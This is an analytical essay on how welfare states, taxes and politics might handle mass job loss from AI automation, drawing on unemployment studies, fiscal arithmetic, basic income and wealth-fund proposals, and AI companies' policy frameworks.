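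As in the research mentioned earlier, the unemployed people in Hoang and Knabe's study enjoyed their days about as much as people with jobs (5.5 versus 5.3 out of 7) but were far less satisfied with life (6.2 versus 7.6 out of 10). However, *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment* (Krueger and Mueller, 2012), an American study, found that unemployed people enjoyed their leisure less than workers did and became less sad when they found a job.

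Unemployed Britons enjoyed volunteering and community activities most, rating them 6.5 out of 7, but spent only 15 minutes a day on them. Those who volunteer may be the ones who like it, so pushing others to join in might not produce the same enjoyment.

Some people may work less because their free time has improved. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2017) studied American men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours had fallen more than those of older men since the early 2000s while their time spent gaming grew. These two trends alone don't show that gaming led them to work less, because people who lose work for any reason have more time to play.

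To get around this, the researchers used time diaries to estimate how much gaming normally increases when someone has more free time. Young men's gaming had grown by more than that, so the researchers concluded that games had become better and made free time more valuable. They estimated that better games reduced young men's working hours by 1.5% to 3.0%, or 36 to 72 minutes of a 40-hour week. That would explain 38% to 79% of the extra decline in young men's hours relative to older men's.

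Critics doubt that games caused the decline. The economist Gray Kimbrough examined the same diaries and thought it more likely that young men lost work first and then filled the time with games, which had also become more socially acceptable. Young men's employment recovered in the late 2010s, when employers were hiring and games were still improving, which supports his view. But Erik Hurst, who co-wrote the original paper, has pointed out that less-educated young men reported being happier as they worked less, which we wouldn't expect if they were desperate for jobs. Better games probably drew some men away from work, but I doubt they account for as much of the decline as the upper estimate implies.

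### Sharing a 20% fall in hours

Suppose a town has 100 workers, each earning $1,000 for a 40-hour week, and machines cut the need for labor by 20%, from 4,000 hours a week to 3,200. Everyone could work 32 hours, or 80 people could keep their full-time jobs while 20 lose theirs. In the table, hourly pay stays at $25, and the unemployed get 60% of their old pay, funded by a tax on the 80 who still work.

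| | Everyone works 32 hours | 80 people work 40 hours, 20 have no job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly pay | $800 each | $1,000 for 80 people, nothing for 20 |
| After tax and benefits | $800 each | $850 for workers, $600 for the unemployed |
| Status | Everyone still has a job | 20 people lose theirs |
| Friends who share a free weekday, out of ten | All ten if the town closes on Fridays, about two if days off are staggered | About two |

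The town's total income is $80,000 a week either way. Taxes could give the 20 unemployed people the same $800 as everyone else, but the other 80 would then work 40 hours for the same income the unemployed received without working. Most workers would probably think this unfair. Sharing the hours equally avoids that dispute, and all 100 people could still go on strike.

Shared free time depends on when people are off as well as how many hours they work. If days off are spread evenly across the five weekdays, someone with ten friends will find only about two of them free on their own day off, which in this respect is no better than being unemployed. Hospitals and shops have to stagger days off, but giving everyone else Friday off would preserve most of the benefit.

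Real firms would find it harder to share hours equally. If AI took over translation but not nursing, a hospital couldn't give some of its nurses' hours to translators. Training and, in the United States, health insurance cost about the same for a 32-hour employee as for a 40-hour one, so employers often prefer fewer people working longer hours. And if the town's workers insisted on $1,000 for 32 hours, each hour would cost 25% more, over twice the increase that French firms faced.

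Much deeper cuts in working hours might still leave people with most of what a job provides besides pay. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used a large British survey that followed the same people over several years. People who moved from unemployment or staying at home into a job of eight hours a week or less had about a 30% lower risk of mental health problems, and longer hours lowered the risk little further. Some of them may have found work because they were already recovering. They also lived in a country where most people worked far more, so the result may not hold if everyone worked so little. Eight hours a week at $25 an hour pays only $200, so most of a household's income would have to come from elsewhere.

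## How automation by AI would differ from these cases

In most of these cases, people with jobs paid for people without them. Danish workers supported unemployed Danes, West Germans supported East Germans, and working Israelis support yeshiva students. Alaska and the Gulf states are exceptions because they sell oil to the rest of the world. Mass automation would leave fewer workers paying and more people needing support. But it would probably also make the economy richer, whereas in Marienthal and East Germany production collapsed along with the jobs.

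Comparisons with welfare states make sense only if people remain in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes one view in which they do, the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over some or nearly all human work while people remain owners and consumers. Others expect the first country with a superintelligent AI to dominate the world, or expect humanity to lose control of AI. Evidence from existing welfare states would be of little use in either case.

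### Taxing wages when few people earn them

Rich countries rely heavily on taxing work. Across the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions each bring in about a quarter of tax revenue. Some of the income tax falls on pensions and investments, so direct taxes on work bring in a little under half of the total. Workers also pay much of the sales tax when they spend their wages.

A simple model shows why this becomes a problem. Suppose a fraction *e* of adults work, all for the same wage, and every other adult gets a benefit worth *b* times that wage. If a tax on wages covers the full cost, the tax rate must be *b*(1 − *e*)/*e*. The table sets the wage at 1 and the benefit at 60% of the wage.

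| Adults with a job | Tax on wages | What a worker keeps | What a non-worker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 26% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 140% | Impossible | 0.60 |

The system would break down well before the tax reached 100%. Once fewer than 60% of adults worked, workers would take home less than the people they support. This tax also pays only for benefits, not schools, hospitals or roads. The United States can manage with about 59% of people over 16 in work because many of the others, such as students and stay-at-home spouses, receive much less than 60% of a wage from the government.

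Now suppose that 30% of adults work and the wage is still 1, but machines have raised output to 3 per adult. The same benefits cost 0.42 per adult, or 14% of output. Wages add up to only 0.3 per adult, so even a 100% tax on them wouldn't cover the benefits. The other 2.7 goes to the owners of capital. If the country could tax that income, a rate of about 16% would cover the benefits.

Irwin and colleagues cite a formula for the maximum share of GDP that taxes on labor can raise: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxed work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, an increase in capital's share from 40% to 90% lowers the maximum from 46% of GDP to under 10%.

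Pulkka and Simanainen (2021), in *Socio-Economic Performance of European Welfare States in Technology-Induced Employment Scenarios*, estimated what mass unemployment would do to the European Union's members and the United Kingdom under existing rules. They used estimates of how easily machines could replace each occupation as the share of its workers who would become unemployed, which ranged from about 30% to 60%. They assigned each of these workers the income and benefits of a similar person who had been unemployed for a year.

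The simulation used a higher and a lower estimate of automation. On average, revenue from income taxes and social contributions fell by 38% under the higher estimate and 32% under the lower, while social spending rose by 19% and 16%. The poverty rate roughly doubled, to 37% and 33%. It stayed below 30% in Denmark, Finland, France and the Benelux countries but passed 40% in Spain, Hungary and several others. Spending rose little in Romania and Croatia because benefits there are low, which limits the strain on the budget but leaves people poor.

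Pulkka and Simanainen see a paradox in the fact that people who expect mass unemployment often call for a basic income, which mass unemployment would make harder to afford. But the simulation leaves out policy changes and any extra income from the machines, so it describes a country that loses wages and gains nothing from automation. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes faster productivity growth in its scenarios for US federal debt, along with job displacement and a higher capital share.

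### Where the money would go

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why income would shift to capital. Production needs both physical equipment and thinking, which until recently only people could supply. If AI could do all the thinking, companies could copy the AI cheaply, and hardware such as chips and robots would be the scarce input. The owners of that hardware would collect a growing share of national income, eventually close to all of it.

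A shift of income from labor to capital through AI automation would increase inequality because each person has only one brain, while capital can accumulate without limit and be inherited. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of listed shares.

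Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that share out capital or the income from it would keep inequality down. Examples include a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income, and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone an ownership stake. Their framework identifies capital as the source of revenue, but it doesn't show how much a government could collect because it leaves out how people and companies would respond to the taxes. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already shift profits to low-tax countries, and AI models are easier to move than factories.

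The extra output would also need buyers. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's economic model for calculating GDP from what the economy can produce without considering whether anyone can afford it. Benefits would help because recipients would spend them. Some supporters of basic income hope AI companies will back it for this reason, but each company would rather have the others fund the benefits its customers spend. The owners could also spend their income on more data centers instead of relying on sales to the public.

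### Do welfare states already know how to do this?

In *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst, argues that "boring, well-established" social democratic policies can deal with AI's effects on income, and that sharing out the gains requires no exotic new ones. He accepts that AI's effects on education or friendship are hard to predict and will need specific solutions.

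Many people already live without a wage, which supports his case. About 163 million of roughly 340 million Americans have a job, so a small majority live on a pension, a benefit, savings or another person's pay. Mechanize's *Life after work* reports that public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP a century ago to between 15% and 35% now. Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate work, so it has an interest in reassuring people, but the trend is real. The 14% of output in the example above is less than these countries spend now, although they would also have to pay for health care.

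The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that automation should weaken a common objection to generous benefits. Voters worry that benefits discourage people from working, but this matters less if the economy needs less human work.

Existing welfare states are strong evidence about what countries can afford but weaker evidence about politics, because most of today's non-workers are children, pensioners and others who aren't expected to work. Taxpayers were once children and expect to become pensioners, but they have usually been much less willing to support healthy adults of working age, as the Israeli dispute over yeshiva students shows.

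City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* argues that an AI-funded welfare state could produce the underclass it is supposed to prevent, by paying people to stay out of work. It recommends removing regulations that make human workers less competitive instead. But the basic income trials suggest that unconditional money reduces work only slightly, if at all, at least over a few years. And if machines could do a job for less than it costs a person to live, deregulation wouldn't make that person employable at a living wage.

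### Would governments still need their citizens?

The money would do little for people if the government had no reason to share it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways that people keep institutions working in their interest. They do it deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and automatically, because no economy or state has ever been able to run without large numbers of people. AI could weaken this automatic influence in three areas.

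- Taxes. A government that lives on the profits of AI has less to gain from educating its citizens or keeping them productive.
- Force. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the government in Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting nearby did not shoot. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of this restraint.
- Law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, people might need an AI just to understand their own rights.

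Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Companies that profited from automation could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder for voters to bring about change.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument using the "resource curse" of oil states. Companies first stop hiring junior staff and then replace the levels above them. Once AI produces most of the income, powerful people have little reason to invest in anyone else. Drago and Laine worry mainly about a small elite, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes people losing power to AI systems that no one really directs.

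Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work and are too old to be drafted, but they vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. An automated society would have an even larger group of voters with a shared interest in benefits. But pensioners also have the support of workers who expect to retire, and most of the people who marched and went on strike over the French pension age were workers.

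A second reply is that countries can fix their institutions in advance, while citizens still have bargaining power. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass AI taxes before those governments lose the incentive to do so. Legal promises in the other cases vary in strength. South Africa's courts can enforce a constitutional right to social assistance, Alaska's supreme court found that the dividend formula didn't bind legislators, and Kuwait's emir suspended parts of the constitution.

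Oil seems to help existing dictators more than it creates new ones, which is moderately reassuring for established democracies. But every oil state needed people to staff its police and army. None of the nine cases shows what a government does when it needs neither its citizens' work nor their obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence it describes.

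### Faster and broader

Rich countries shortened working hours over more than a century, while East Germany lost a third of its jobs in four years. Job losses from AI could be closer to the East German pace. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* quotes Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years.

Benefit offices would struggle with a shock like that. US employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020. Congress wanted to replace people's lost wages, but many states' computer systems couldn't calculate individual amounts, so it added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. Many people received more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks or months for their first payment. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programs cost $100 billion to $135 billion. Governments can evidently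 pay many people quickly, but the payments will be crude unless governments improve their systems beforehand.

Some harm could begin before AI replaces workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that companies and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to make useless. A 19-year-old might reasonably decide against five years of training as an accountant, even if accountants turned out to be needed for another 20 years.

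The breadth of AI matters as well as its speed. A worker who loses a factory job can retrain for office work, but that doesn't help if AI is replacing office workers too. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) concedes that retraining and job matching may not be enough to restore full employment if AI can replace people across most of the economy.

Widespread job loss could make unemployment less shameful, but automation would probably displace only some people at first, even if it eventually reached everyone. The worst period for the unemployed might therefore come early, when a fifth of adults had lost their jobs and their neighbors still thought they should find new ones.

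The effects could last longest for young people. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment early in life may leave especially deep psychological scars that remain after someone finds work. Researchers disagree about how common such scars are. A recent American study cast doubt on whether they exist, but a German study using the same methods found harm that lasted at least five years.

### Who would play the part of West Germany?

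East Germany could rely on West Germany, where most people still had jobs. If automation reduced the need for workers in every country, no country would have an unaffected workforce to tax. A country with profitable AI companies could tax them and wouldn't need outside help, but a country that imported its AI would be in a much worse position.

Suppose a South African call center employs 100 people at $10,000 a year each to answer calls for a British bank, and the government collects 20% of their pay, or $200,000, in taxes. The call center replaces them with an American AI service that costs $300,000. If it keeps the other $700,000 as profit, South Africa's 27% corporate tax brings in $189,000, nearly as much as before. But if the bank demands a lower price, or buys the AI service directly, most of that revenue disappears and South Africa has 100 more people to support.

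Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their framework and observe that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether AI income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that nobody controls, since the country's people don't get it either way. A national basic income funded by capital taxes would do little for a country whose AI capital is all abroad. The country would need a way to tax AI where people use it, or an agreement with the countries where the owners live. Germany's transfers after 1990 drew complaints even though a shared national identity and a single government helped justify them. Rich countries' foreign aid budgets give little reason to expect similar generosity across borders.

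### Why Chan and colleagues think cash isn't enough

Chan and colleagues conclude that people can live well without paid work, but that purely material support such as a basic income would be "highly insufficient". They give three reasons: cash doesn't replace the structure, status and purpose of a job, it can leave people dependent on whoever pays, and it doesn't change other people's expectation that healthy adults should work.

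"What Existing Welfare States Reveal About Social Stability Under Mass Labor Automation" recommends giving people as much choice as possible over how and when they leave work, and protecting their ability to influence decisions afterwards. It also recommends a range of alternatives to ordinary jobs, including volunteering, civic roles and state employment, because people differ in how much structure they want. Swedish lottery winners, for example, had a real choice about work, and many took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours instead of quitting.

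The evidence for choice is strong because studies of retirees, mothers and the unemployed agree. The claim about cash is less secure. Chan and colleagues excluded basic income studies from their review, partly because most participants in them have jobs. The German trial found gains in wellbeing, but nearly all its participants had jobs, so it doesn't refute the review. However, the review doesn't show how people without jobs would fare on a generous, permanent income. The closest case is retirement, where a secure pension and a respectable status seem to be enough for most people.

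Chan and colleagues also say that basic income might do better in a society with a weaker work norm. They want strong safety nets as well as the alternatives to work, and they don't argue against paying people.

### What voters want

Americans seem to agree that jobs are better than cash. Bruenig cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic research firm, in which 54% wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% preferred direct income support. Forty-nine percent supported a special tax on those who profit from AI.

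A much larger survey found more support for basic income. In 2024 the OECD's Risks That Matter survey asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries about AI for the first time. About 35% of those who answered thought AI was likely to take their job or job opportunities within five years, with little difference between education levels. The share was over half in Turkey and South Korea but only about 20% in Austria and Estonia. The table shows approximate support for four policies, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and job security.

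| Policy | People who expect AI to take their job | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes on robots | 60% | 47% |
| Basic income | 55% | 50% |
| Retraining | 53% | Over 60% |
| More unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Nearly half |

Retraining is less popular among the people it is meant to help. They may doubt that it works or need help sooner than a course can provide it. People who think many benefit claimants are undeserving tend to prefer robot taxes and retraining, both of which keep work at the center of life. Poorer people are more likely to favor basic income and higher unemployment benefits.

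The two surveys may be compatible. The OECD let people support several policies, while the American poll seems to have asked which approach they preferred. Many people may like a basic income but prefer a good job. Supporting a policy in a survey also has no consequences, and Swiss voters overwhelmingly rejected a basic income when they voted on a real proposal. To keep voters' support, a government would probably have to offer jobs as well as money, at wages closer to Marienthal's than Kuwait's.

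### Anthropic's three scenarios

Brookings sorts proposals for AI and jobs into brakes that slow automation, steers that influence employers and workers, buffers that strengthen the safety net, and shifts that change the role of paid work or the ownership of AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes some of each and sets out what the US government should do at three levels of unemployment.

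| Unemployment | Main proposals | Evidence from the cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 5% | Training grants, easier job licensing, incentives to keep staff, insurance that tops up pay in a worse job, broader investment accounts | French tax cuts saved jobs, but each cost 63% of a year's gross wage |
| About 10% | Higher unemployment insurance, help for the hardest-hit industries, relief for basic needs, incentives to slow displacement | Danish insurance protects low earners, but deaths still rose after plant closures |
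| Unprecedented | New taxes, basic income, public wealth funds, shares for citizens | Only short trials and small dividends |

Anthropic sells AI, which gives it a reason to present job losses as manageable. But it says fairly frankly that money won't be enough and that it doesn't know what to do in the third scenario. It has promised $200 million for research on these policies and $150 million for a fellowship program.

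The unemployment rate would be a poor warning sign, since in East Germany it was only about half the share of jobs that had disappeared. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income. The second and third scenarios are also far apart. US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, so the 20% that Amodei has warned of would not be unprecedented, but it would be far above the level the 10% plan is meant for.

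The cases give some support to the proposal to slow the rollout of AI. Gradual change gives people more chance to retire or change jobs by choice, and gives benefit offices time to prepare. But a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors, so voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough.

### Basic income, wealth funds and taxes on AI

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that early policy actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he expects a significant fraction of workers to need long-term income support. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Given the arithmetic above, taxing capital is the right direction. But a tax on AI companies alone might miss most of the gains, because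 many would go to the businesses that use AI to replace their staff. A capital gains tax usually collects nothing until an owner sells, so the richest shareholders could put off paying for decades.

Altman has moved away from relying on cash. In May he said fixed payments alone would not be enough and favored public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing power (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Altman has also met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a fund that would hold stock in AI companies for the public, according to Huamani.

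Ownership has two advantages over a fixed payment. The income from it grows as capital takes more of the national income, and it gives people the kind of rightful share that Ferguson wants for South Africans. But most people couldn't do much with computing power except sell it, so universal basic compute would probably end up as a cash payment that rose and fell with the price of computing.

A wealth fund would also have to be enormous. At Norway's 3% spending rate, paying each American adult $12,000 a year would take $400,000 per adult, or over $100 trillion in total, which is far more than the US stock market is worth. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, and half of that would come to about $1,400 per American, enough to pay each roughly $40 a year. AI companies would be worth much more if they replaced most human labor, so the public would gain most by getting its shares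 early. Alaska's experience suggests that voters should also decide in advance how to divide the money between dividends and public services.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. If a customer bought $1 of AI output and the tax was 10%, the provider would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud companies that run the models would check the token count. If the count couldn't be verified, the government would use an average for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system. How to tax companies or people who run models on their own machines is an unsolved problem.

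The main attraction of a token tax is that the revenue goes to the country where people use the AI, so South Africa could tax the use of an American AI model. But Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging companies from investing in AI. The call center that replaced its 100 employees would therefore pay no token tax. Governments would have to collect from it in some other way, such as by taxing its profits or what its customers buy.
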